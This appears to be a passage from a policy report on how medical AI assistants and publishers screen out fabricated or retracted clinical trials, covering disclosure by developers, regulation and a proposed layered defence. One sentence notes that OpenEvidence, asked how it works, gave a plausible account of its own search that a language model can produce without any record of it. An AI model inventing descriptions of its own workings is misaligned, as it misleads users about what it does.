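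On ethics, by contrast, North American trials did worst and African trials best, although ten African trials are too few for a firm comparison. Most failures came from poor reporting, usually a missing approval number. Weber and colleagues did not confirm a lack of approval or consent in any of the 188 trials. Checks on ethics approval may therefore be unfair to honest researchers generally, without consistently favouring rich countries.

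Some differences come from the records available to the assessors. Only ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, published the date on which investigators submitted their registration. That date was the only evidence of timely registration for 25 of the 109 trials that passed. A team that submitted on time to another registry could look late if that registry took weeks to post the registration. The assessors also searched for ethics committees in English and found no official directory for Iraq or Russia.

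Pscheidl and colleagues make a substantial case for strict registration rules. They argue that investigators anywhere in the world can register a trial with little money or staff, and that medical journal editors have required it since 2004 and the World Health Organization since 2005. Registration lets a reviewer see whether investigators changed their main outcome after looking at the results. Without it, investigators can hide that change and make their trial look better than an honestly registered one. Pscheidl and colleagues also expect researchers to register more reliably if reviewers stop using unregistered trials.

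This reply is stronger for recent trials than for old ones. Pscheidl and colleagues cite a survey of about 10,000 trial reports from 2018, in which only 42% complied. *Randomised trials relevant to mental health conducted in low and middle-income countries*, a 2008 survey, reports that registries in Latin America and Africa were still preparing to meet international requirements. The pregnancy and childbirth tool therefore checks registration only for trials from 2010 onwards, and an assistant could easily apply the same cut-off.

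The two Würzburg analyses also make different recommendations. Pscheidl and colleagues favour restricting reviews of recent trials to those registered in time. Weber and colleagues recommend keeping trials with unclear ethics approval and testing whether the results change without them. The difference makes sense, because anyone can normally check a trial's registration date, while a missing approval number may mean only that the journal did not ask for it.

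There are no comparable data by country for checks on staffing, team size and plausibility. Someone who has never worked in a crowded public hospital may underestimate how quickly such a hospital can recruit patients. In the INSPECT-SR survey of 71 experts, some respondents warned that certain checks require local knowledge. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that they recruited few people outside Europe, Australia and North America. Five respondents worked in Africa, one in South America and, as far as the records show, none in Asia, although Asian trials were the largest regional group in the COVID-19 sample.

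One respondent proposed using a study's country as a check. Wilkinson and colleagues called this contentious, since it would discriminate against honest researchers and there is little good evidence on how fabrication varies between countries. The final tool does not include it. Carlisle's figures by country don't provide that evidence, because suspicion influenced which datasets he requested. Retraction counts don't provide it either. Núñez-Núñez and colleagues list 299 retracted clinical studies from the United States, 281 from Japan, 245 from China, 192 from Germany and 98 from India, but these are totals, not rates, and Fujii and Boldt probably account for many of the Japanese and German retractions.

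A developer might still want to use country because the chance that a flagged trial is fabricated depends on the base rate, but this would harm honest researchers in countries with high rates. Suppose that 25% of trials from one country and 5% from another are fabricated. A trial flagged by the illustrative screen would have a 73% chance of being fabricated if it came from the first country and a 30% chance if it came from the second. Under the rules above, the assistant would exclude the first trial and only add a warning to the second, even if the two reports had identical faults. An honest team in the first country could do nothing about the difference. Even if a screen leaves out country, language, hospital names or registries can act as proxies for it, so a developer would have to measure the false-alarm rate for each region separately.

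### Legal risk

Mo and colleagues warn that a wrong public flag can also damage the reputations of the people named on the paper. In many countries, researchers can sue over such a false statement. Fear of legal action already slows retractions by publishers, who usually investigate one paper at a time. A developer that screened 100,000 trials at the illustrative accuracy and labelled every flagged one "fabricated" would wrongly accuse the researchers behind 9,500 genuine trials.

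Careful wording reduces this risk. A warning could state that the investigators registered a trial three months after recruitment ended and link to the registry entry. Readers can check that statement, and it remains true even if the data are genuine. But an accurate fact can still mislead under a heading that implies fraud, so the developer would have to choose the label and its placement carefully too.

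Silently excluding a paper would avoid a public accusation, but an international panel's recommendations on trial integrity point towards a right of reply. *Cairo Consensus Statement on Research Integrity of Randomised Clinical Trials* (Chien, Khan and colleagues, 2024) recommends that institutions and journals support complainants and authors equally and protect honest trialists from harassment. It also recommends letting trialists submit independent expert reports when a journal investigates them. The panel calls for research on whether integrity tests are valid, which an author disputing an automated flag would have good reason to ask about. These recommendations are for journals and institutions, so a developer would have to set up its own appeals process, with people who can read the evidence.

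### Warnings that readers ignore

A developer can avoid wrongly excluding trials by warning about every doubtful one instead, but warnings protect patients only if clinicians act on them. At the illustrative accuracy, seven in ten warnings would be about genuine trials. A clinician who checked several and found nothing wrong might reasonably stop checking the rest.

Strict checklists would make this worse. An assistant using RIA's standards would put warnings on 138 of the 195 randomised COVID-19 trials (71%). In the fertility meta-analysis *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*, all 14 full-text trials without shared data failed TRACT, often because of registration. If every trial on a question carries the same warning, a clinician cannot use it to choose between them.

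Even formal retraction notices often have little effect. Mo and colleagues cite a finding that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a journal retracted a trial they had included. Some review authors may never have learned of the retraction, so this figure does not measure how often clinicians would ignore an on-screen warning. It does suggest that developers should not assume readers will act on a notice.

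The best action in the earlier example also changes if clinicians become so used to warnings that they often ignore them. Suppose each warning prevents only 10% of the harm from a fabricated trial, instead of 50%, and causes 4% of the loss from excluding a genuine one, instead of 20%. The threshold for exclusion then falls from a 35% chance of fabrication to 26%. The trial with a 30% chance of fabrication should now be excluded instead of shown with a warning, even though the evidence against it is the same.

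## What developers, publishers and regulators do now

Developers of medical AI assistants publish a good deal about where they get the papers their products use, but very little about how they remove untrustworthy ones. None of the developers of the four products in the table below says it screens for fabricated studies that journals have not retracted.

### What the developers disclose

The table draws on the companies' pages and statements to journalists, and on librarians' descriptions. "Not stated" means the information is in none of these sources, so a company may have a safeguard it has not described.

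| Tool | Sources | Preprints | Retraction data | Screen for unretracted fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | Licensed journals, guidelines, Cochrane reviews, PubMed, US health agencies | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Consensus | About 200 million papers; about 8 million documents in medical mode | Not stated | Publishers, aggregators, Retraction Watch and web crawling; update schedule not stated | Not stated |
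| Elicit | 138 million papers | Yes | OpenAlex; update schedule not stated | None: the company says it cannot yet judge which papers to trust |
| UpToDate Expert AI | UpToDate's own articles | Not stated | Not stated | Editors appraise studies; no specific screen stated |

OpenEvidence says it relies on peer-reviewed medical literature instead of the open internet, a principle it calls "gold in, gold out" (Knowledgespeak). It has full access to the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the JAMA Network's journals, a licence from a network of cancer centres that writes guidelines, and material from PubMed and two US agencies (Healthcare Brew, *OpenEvidence offers ‘ChatGPT for doctors’ and learns only from verified medical journals*, 2025). Wiley has since agreed to license more than 400 journals and books, including Cochrane's database of reviews (R&D World). Springer Nature's content followed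 on 5 August 2026 (*Springer Nature and OpenEvidence announce agreement to maximise exposure of trusted findings*, 2026).

An OpenEvidence executive told Healthcare Brew that the company adds new material as soon as it comes out, and Wiley says its feed will update within a day of publication. A feed that fast could also deliver retractions, because retraction notices are published too. But OpenEvidence would have to link each notice to its stored copy of the retracted paper, and it has not said whether it does. It also has not said whether it excludes preprints. Its emphasis on peer review suggests that it does, but PubMed, one of its sources, includes some preprints.

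Few outsiders can check how these assistants screen studies. OpenEvidence requires users to prove that they are health professionals, so the medical librarian Michelle Kraft, quoted in UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence*, could not get in to examine its sources. A clinician can ask the tool how it works, but the answer is not company documentation. In a comment on Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic*, a reader pasted OpenEvidence's reply to such a question. The reply described a search that weighs study design, source credibility and recency, but did not mention retractions. It is weak evidence even for the features it lists, because a language model can easily produce a plausible account of software it has no record of.

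Tests of answer quality don't show whether an assistant screens out fabricated studies. In one comparison quoted by UBC Wiki, 149 physicians judged answers to 620 real clinical questions and to others from a standard benchmark. They preferred OpenEvidence to three general models on source quality and other measures. Another comparison found that general models did better than both OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. A physician who rates sources by journal and study type would presumably give the top rating to a fabricated trial in a good journal.

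Consensus combines retraction data from several sources and has described that data more fully than OpenEvidence has. It is also the only one of the four that outsiders tested both before and after a fix. UBC Wiki's *Consensus* describes the full index as peer-reviewed papers from Semantic Scholar (a free catalogue of research) and other sources. Semantic Scholar also holds preprints, so this description may overstate how much of the index is peer-reviewed.

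Elicit is the most open about its limits. On its limitations page, the company acknowledges that the literature contains fraud and that its tool "summarizes the findings of a bad study just like" those of a good one. It offers users "imperfect heuristics", such as citation counts, the journal, sample size and critiques by other researchers. Critiques are the most useful of these for catching a fabricated trial, but they exist only if someone has already published doubts about it.

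Elicit told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that it removes papers that OpenAlex flags as retracted and was working on adding other sources. It is unclear how quickly it removes a newly flagged paper. According to a page published by Elicit, its alerts are updated daily from OpenAlex, and its reports and paper searches are updated weekly from Semantic Scholar and PubMed. The page doesn't cover retractions, and no article title in Elicit's help centre mentions them. Unless the user has a subscription and installs a browser extension, Elicit reads only the title and abstract of a paywalled paper, which isn't enough for most of the checks in INSPECT-SR.

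UpToDate Expert AI answers only from the articles in UpToDate, a reference work that doctors write for other doctors, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical intelligence for the entire care continuum*. More than 7,600 clinicians write and edit the articles. Under Wolters Kluwer's *Editorial Policy*, last reviewed in June 2025, the editors monitor over 450 journals, and at least two physicians besides the author review each topic. The policy sets out how editors grade evidence but has no procedure for retracted or suspect studies. The editors may well remove retracted trials when they learn of them, but the policy does not require them to check for retractions.

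The large AI companies have also entered this market. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Healthcare, which it advertised as citing peer-reviewed studies and clinical guidelines, and Anthropic introduced Claude for Healthcare, which can search PubMed. A PubMed connection gives the model access to PubMed's retraction labels, but the model still has to detect the label and include the warning in its answer. Neither company presented its product as a screen for fabricated studies.

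General research tools differ in whether they screen out retracted papers. Tay reports that Scopus AI and the Web of Science Research Assistant exclude them. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes Ai2 ScholarQA, told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that its tool did not automatically detect or remove retracted papers. Perplexity replied only that it does not claim to be completely accurate.

### What source restriction protects against

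Restricting an assistant to guidelines, Cochrane reviews and licensed journals lets it rely on screening that other people have already done. Journal editors have rejected some bad manuscripts, reviewers have left some suspect trials out of their analyses, and guideline panels have compared each result with the rest of the evidence. The restriction also excludes blog posts and preprints, like those on bixonimania, which are the easiest way for fabricated material to reach an assistant.

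Protection against fabricated studies is strongest when an assistant's sources have a policy on untrustworthy trials. Cochrane announced that its reviews would inform OpenEvidence's answers. Review authors who follow Cochrane's policy on problematic studies have to deal with retracted trials, but that policy dates only from 2021, and an older review gets a warning only if someone notices that a trial it includes has been retracted.

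Even clinical guidelines sometimes cite retracted papers. In *Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines*, Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer compared the references of 20,553 guidelines with a list of 63,047 retractions and found 487 guidelines that cited retracted papers. Their abstract is unclear about how many of these citations came before the retraction, but 107 of the guidelines cited a paper retracted more than five years earlier.

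The team also examined 42 citations by hand. It found doubts about the cited paper's methods or conclusions in only two, and no mention of the retraction in any. Most of the papers were cited as background or to support a claim or recommendation. The team could not find a retraction notice for four references, so the larger counts probably include some errors. The 487 guidelines are only about 2% of the total, so most guidelines appear to cite no papers known to be retracted.

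A fabricated trial can reach an assistant through an approved source even if the trial is outside the index. Suppose a 2014 review pooled the trial with five others, a 2016 guideline cited the review, and an assistant cites the guideline in 2026. Checking the guideline and the review for retractions finds nothing, because neither has been retracted. A retraction check could find the problem only if it covered the trials inside the review, two steps away from the assistant's citation, and the journal had retracted the fabricated one.

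A fabricated trial can also reach UpToDate's articles through a systematic review, which the editors may rely on when a good recent one exists. But a human-edited reference work is easy to correct. Once an editor removes the trial from an article, UpToDate's AI tool has a corrected source for every later answer, whereas OpenEvidence may still retrieve the trial from the original paper, a review or a guideline.

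Restricting an assistant to selected sources can also make its errors more convincing, because a clinician has less reason to question a result that appears under Cochrane's name or in a national guideline. Developers seem aware of the limits of what they vouch for. OpenEvidence, for example, states in its terms of use that including third-party resources "does not imply our endorsement".

### Publishers' checks before publication

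Journals are better placed than assistants to catch a fabricated trial, because an editor can demand the data before accepting the paper, as *Anaesthesia* has done. Most publishers rely on lighter checks, such as plagiarism software, image screening and tools that look for signs of a paper mill.

The main shared system is the STM Integrity Hub, which belongs to STM, the international trade association of academic publishers. Participating publishers can run automated checks on a submitted manuscript. Some checks detect signs that a paper mill produced it, and another detects whether it was submitted to several journals at once, which a single publisher cannot tell from its own submissions. Editors receive the results as warnings and make the decision themselves.

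This work helps an assistant only indirectly, by keeping a rejected paper out of the index if no other journal publishes it. If another journal does, the assistant receives the paper with no record of the earlier doubts. This happens often enough to matter, since 24 of the trials in which Carlisle found false data were later published. None of the agreements with OpenEvidence described above includes a stated provision for sharing integrity-check results.

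Publishers have good reasons to keep their screening results private, since manuscripts are confidential and secrecy makes it harder for paper mills to adapt. But a publisher could share narrower information about the papers it publishes, such as a record that an editor checked the trial's registration or examined its dataset. This would give the assistant evidence in a trial's favor without accusing anyone.

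The new licences would be a natural place to require publishers to send developers every retraction and expression of concern, and to require developers to act on each one within a day. NISO already recommends that publishers send machine-readable retraction notices to the databases that received the original paper, and an assistant with a licensed feed is arguably one of those databases. Patients would gain more from these requirements than from faster delivery of new articles.

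### What the rules require

In the United States, assistants for clinicians can largely avoid review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 takes decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices.
- It displays or analyses medical information, about a patient or in general.
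- It supports health professionals' decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Neither the Act nor the guidance requires developers to check whether the studies behind a recommendation are genuine. The Act lists peer-reviewed studies and clinical guidelines as examples of general medical information, and a fabricated trial in a journal appears to be a peer-reviewed study. The fourth condition encourages developers to show their sources, which helps clinicians who open the paper and read it critically. But it relies on clinicians being able to judge the sources they see, and the German experiment with false abstracts gives little support for that.

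In the European Union, an assistant counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as guiding the treatment of individual patients, but not if it only searches a library. Many assistants fall between the two, so how a developer describes its product can affect which rules apply. Software that informs treatment decisions usually needs approval from an independent assessor, called a notified body. The maker must also collect and critically appraise clinical evidence on the device itself, but no rule specifically requires the same scrutiny of every study the device cites.

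The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems in medical devices that need approval. The data that developers use to train, validate and test these systems must be relevant and, as far as possible, free of errors. A regulator could argue that this should cover fabricated studies, but the Act does not mention them, and an index that the software searches at answer time is not clearly training data. Assistants do not have to meet these duties yet. The original timetable applies them to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2028.

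RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis) is guidance for people who use or build AI tools for systematic reviews. Cochrane and three other evidence organisations endorsed it in 2025. Under RAISE, review authors are responsible for the finished review, including any part that AI produced, and should report how they used AI. Developers should be open about how their tools work and how well they perform. The guidance is voluntary and does not cover assistants that answer clinical questions at the bedside. It also includes no specific test for whether the included trials are genuine. Cochrane covers that in a separate policy on problematic studies.

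A regulator could close part of this gap by requiring each developer to disclose which retraction data its assistant uses, how often the developer updates the data and what the assistant does when it finds a match. All three are easy to verify, and the rule would not require anyone to prove that a study is fabricated.

### A layered design

A developer could assemble a reasonable defence from existing methods. Researchers or companies have tried most of them separately, but nobody has published a test of the whole system.

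| Layer | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Match citations against retraction records at answer time | Consensus cited far fewer retracted papers after adding better data; no published test of a lookup at answer time |
| Check the trials inside reviews and guidelines | Library software flags retracted references; untested in an assistant |
| Use software to select trials for human review | Reviewers usually kept INSPECT-AI's suggestions; accuracy against known fabrications unknown |
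| Have people review the most-cited trials | Users have tested INSPECT-SR for time and usability; sensitivity unknown |
| Show warnings | Models respond well to explicit labels; effect on clinicians who use assistants untested |

**Retraction matching.** The developer keeps a local copy of a combined retraction list and refreshes it every working day. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *SPI-Hub* merges the Retraction Watch database with records from PubMed and Crossref, and it includes expressions of concern. A combined list is necessary because databases disagree so widely. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* had to merge 11 of them to arrive at 85,392 items. Some retractions will still be missing. Ivan Oransky, Retraction Watch's cofounder, told MIT Technology Review that the Retraction Watch database is not comprehensive.

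The software checks every paper before the model reads it and checks every citation again before the user sees the answer. Tay recommends excluding retracted papers by default. If a user wants one for historical reasons, he suggests giving the model the retraction notice and having ordinary software, rather than the model, mark the citation as retracted.

His tests show why this task should not be left to the model. He chose a 2020 paper that its authors and journal had quietly retracted and that no other journal article had discussed. Ai2 ScholarQA, which had flagged a famous retraction, summarised this paper without a warning. Undermind missed the famous retraction but caught this one, apparently because its record for the paper had "RETRACTED" in the title.

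Uploaded files need the same lookup. Tay gave several tools a PDF with a large retraction stamp across the page and asked for a summary. ChatGPT, running OpenAI's o3 model, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM all summarised the paper without mentioning the stamp. Stronger models have since replaced these, but developers do not need to rely on a model to detect the stamp, because software can extract the paper's DOI from the file and look it up.

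Third Iron's *About Article Retractions* describes how LibKey, a service that links library users to articles, marks "second order" retractions, meaning retracted papers in an article's reference list. The company stresses that a mark does not necessarily mean the article is flawed. An assistant could do the same for the reviews and guidelines it cites, and also check the references of any review that a guideline cites. References can be checked in bulk. For *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews*, researchers used a short program to match 10,409 retracted paper-mill articles against the references of systematic reviews. Before the assistant shows a strong warning, a person should confirm that the review pooled data from the retracted trial.

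A developer can select trials for human review by counting which ones its assistant cites most often and adding those that weigh heavily in frequently cited reviews. Software such as INSPECT-AI then gathers the registration dates and notices, while other programs test the arithmetic in the tables. Two trained reviewers finish the assessment with INSPECT-SR. They could cover about 2,000 trials a year at the pace of the tool's testers. Paying them would be a small expense for a company with hundreds of thousands of users.

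Cochrane reviews already list the studies their authors excluded and give reasons. An assistant with a licence for those reviews could extract the trials rejected as untrustworthy and warn users whenever it retrieved one from another source. OpenEvidence has such a licence but has not announced anything of this kind.

The value of human review depends mainly on how many citations it covers. In the earlier illustration, a retraction filter let through 86% of citations to fabricated trials when journals retracted one in five of them after three years. Suppose that the reviewed trials account for half of the remaining citations and that reviewers catch 70% of the fabricated ones. The share that gets through falls to

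0.86 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) = 56%.

If the reviewed trials account for 80% of the remaining citations, it falls to 38%. The 70% is an assumption, and skilful fabrications would lower it. The reviewers may also not reach new trials in time.

**Warnings.** The assistant excludes trials that are retracted or very likely fabricated, and adds a warning to those with less serious doubts. The thresholds depend on the harm from each kind of error. The warning belongs beside the sentence that relies on the trial, since many readers never open the reference list. It should give a checkable fact, not an accusation. The developer should reserve warnings for trials that a person has reviewed and for formal notices from journals, so that they stay rare enough for clinicians to notice.

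A developer could test this layer fairly cheaply by randomly assigning clinicians to see the same answers with or without warnings, and including some warnings on sound trials. The results would show how often warnings stop clinicians from relying on doubtful trials, and how often they do the same for sound ones.
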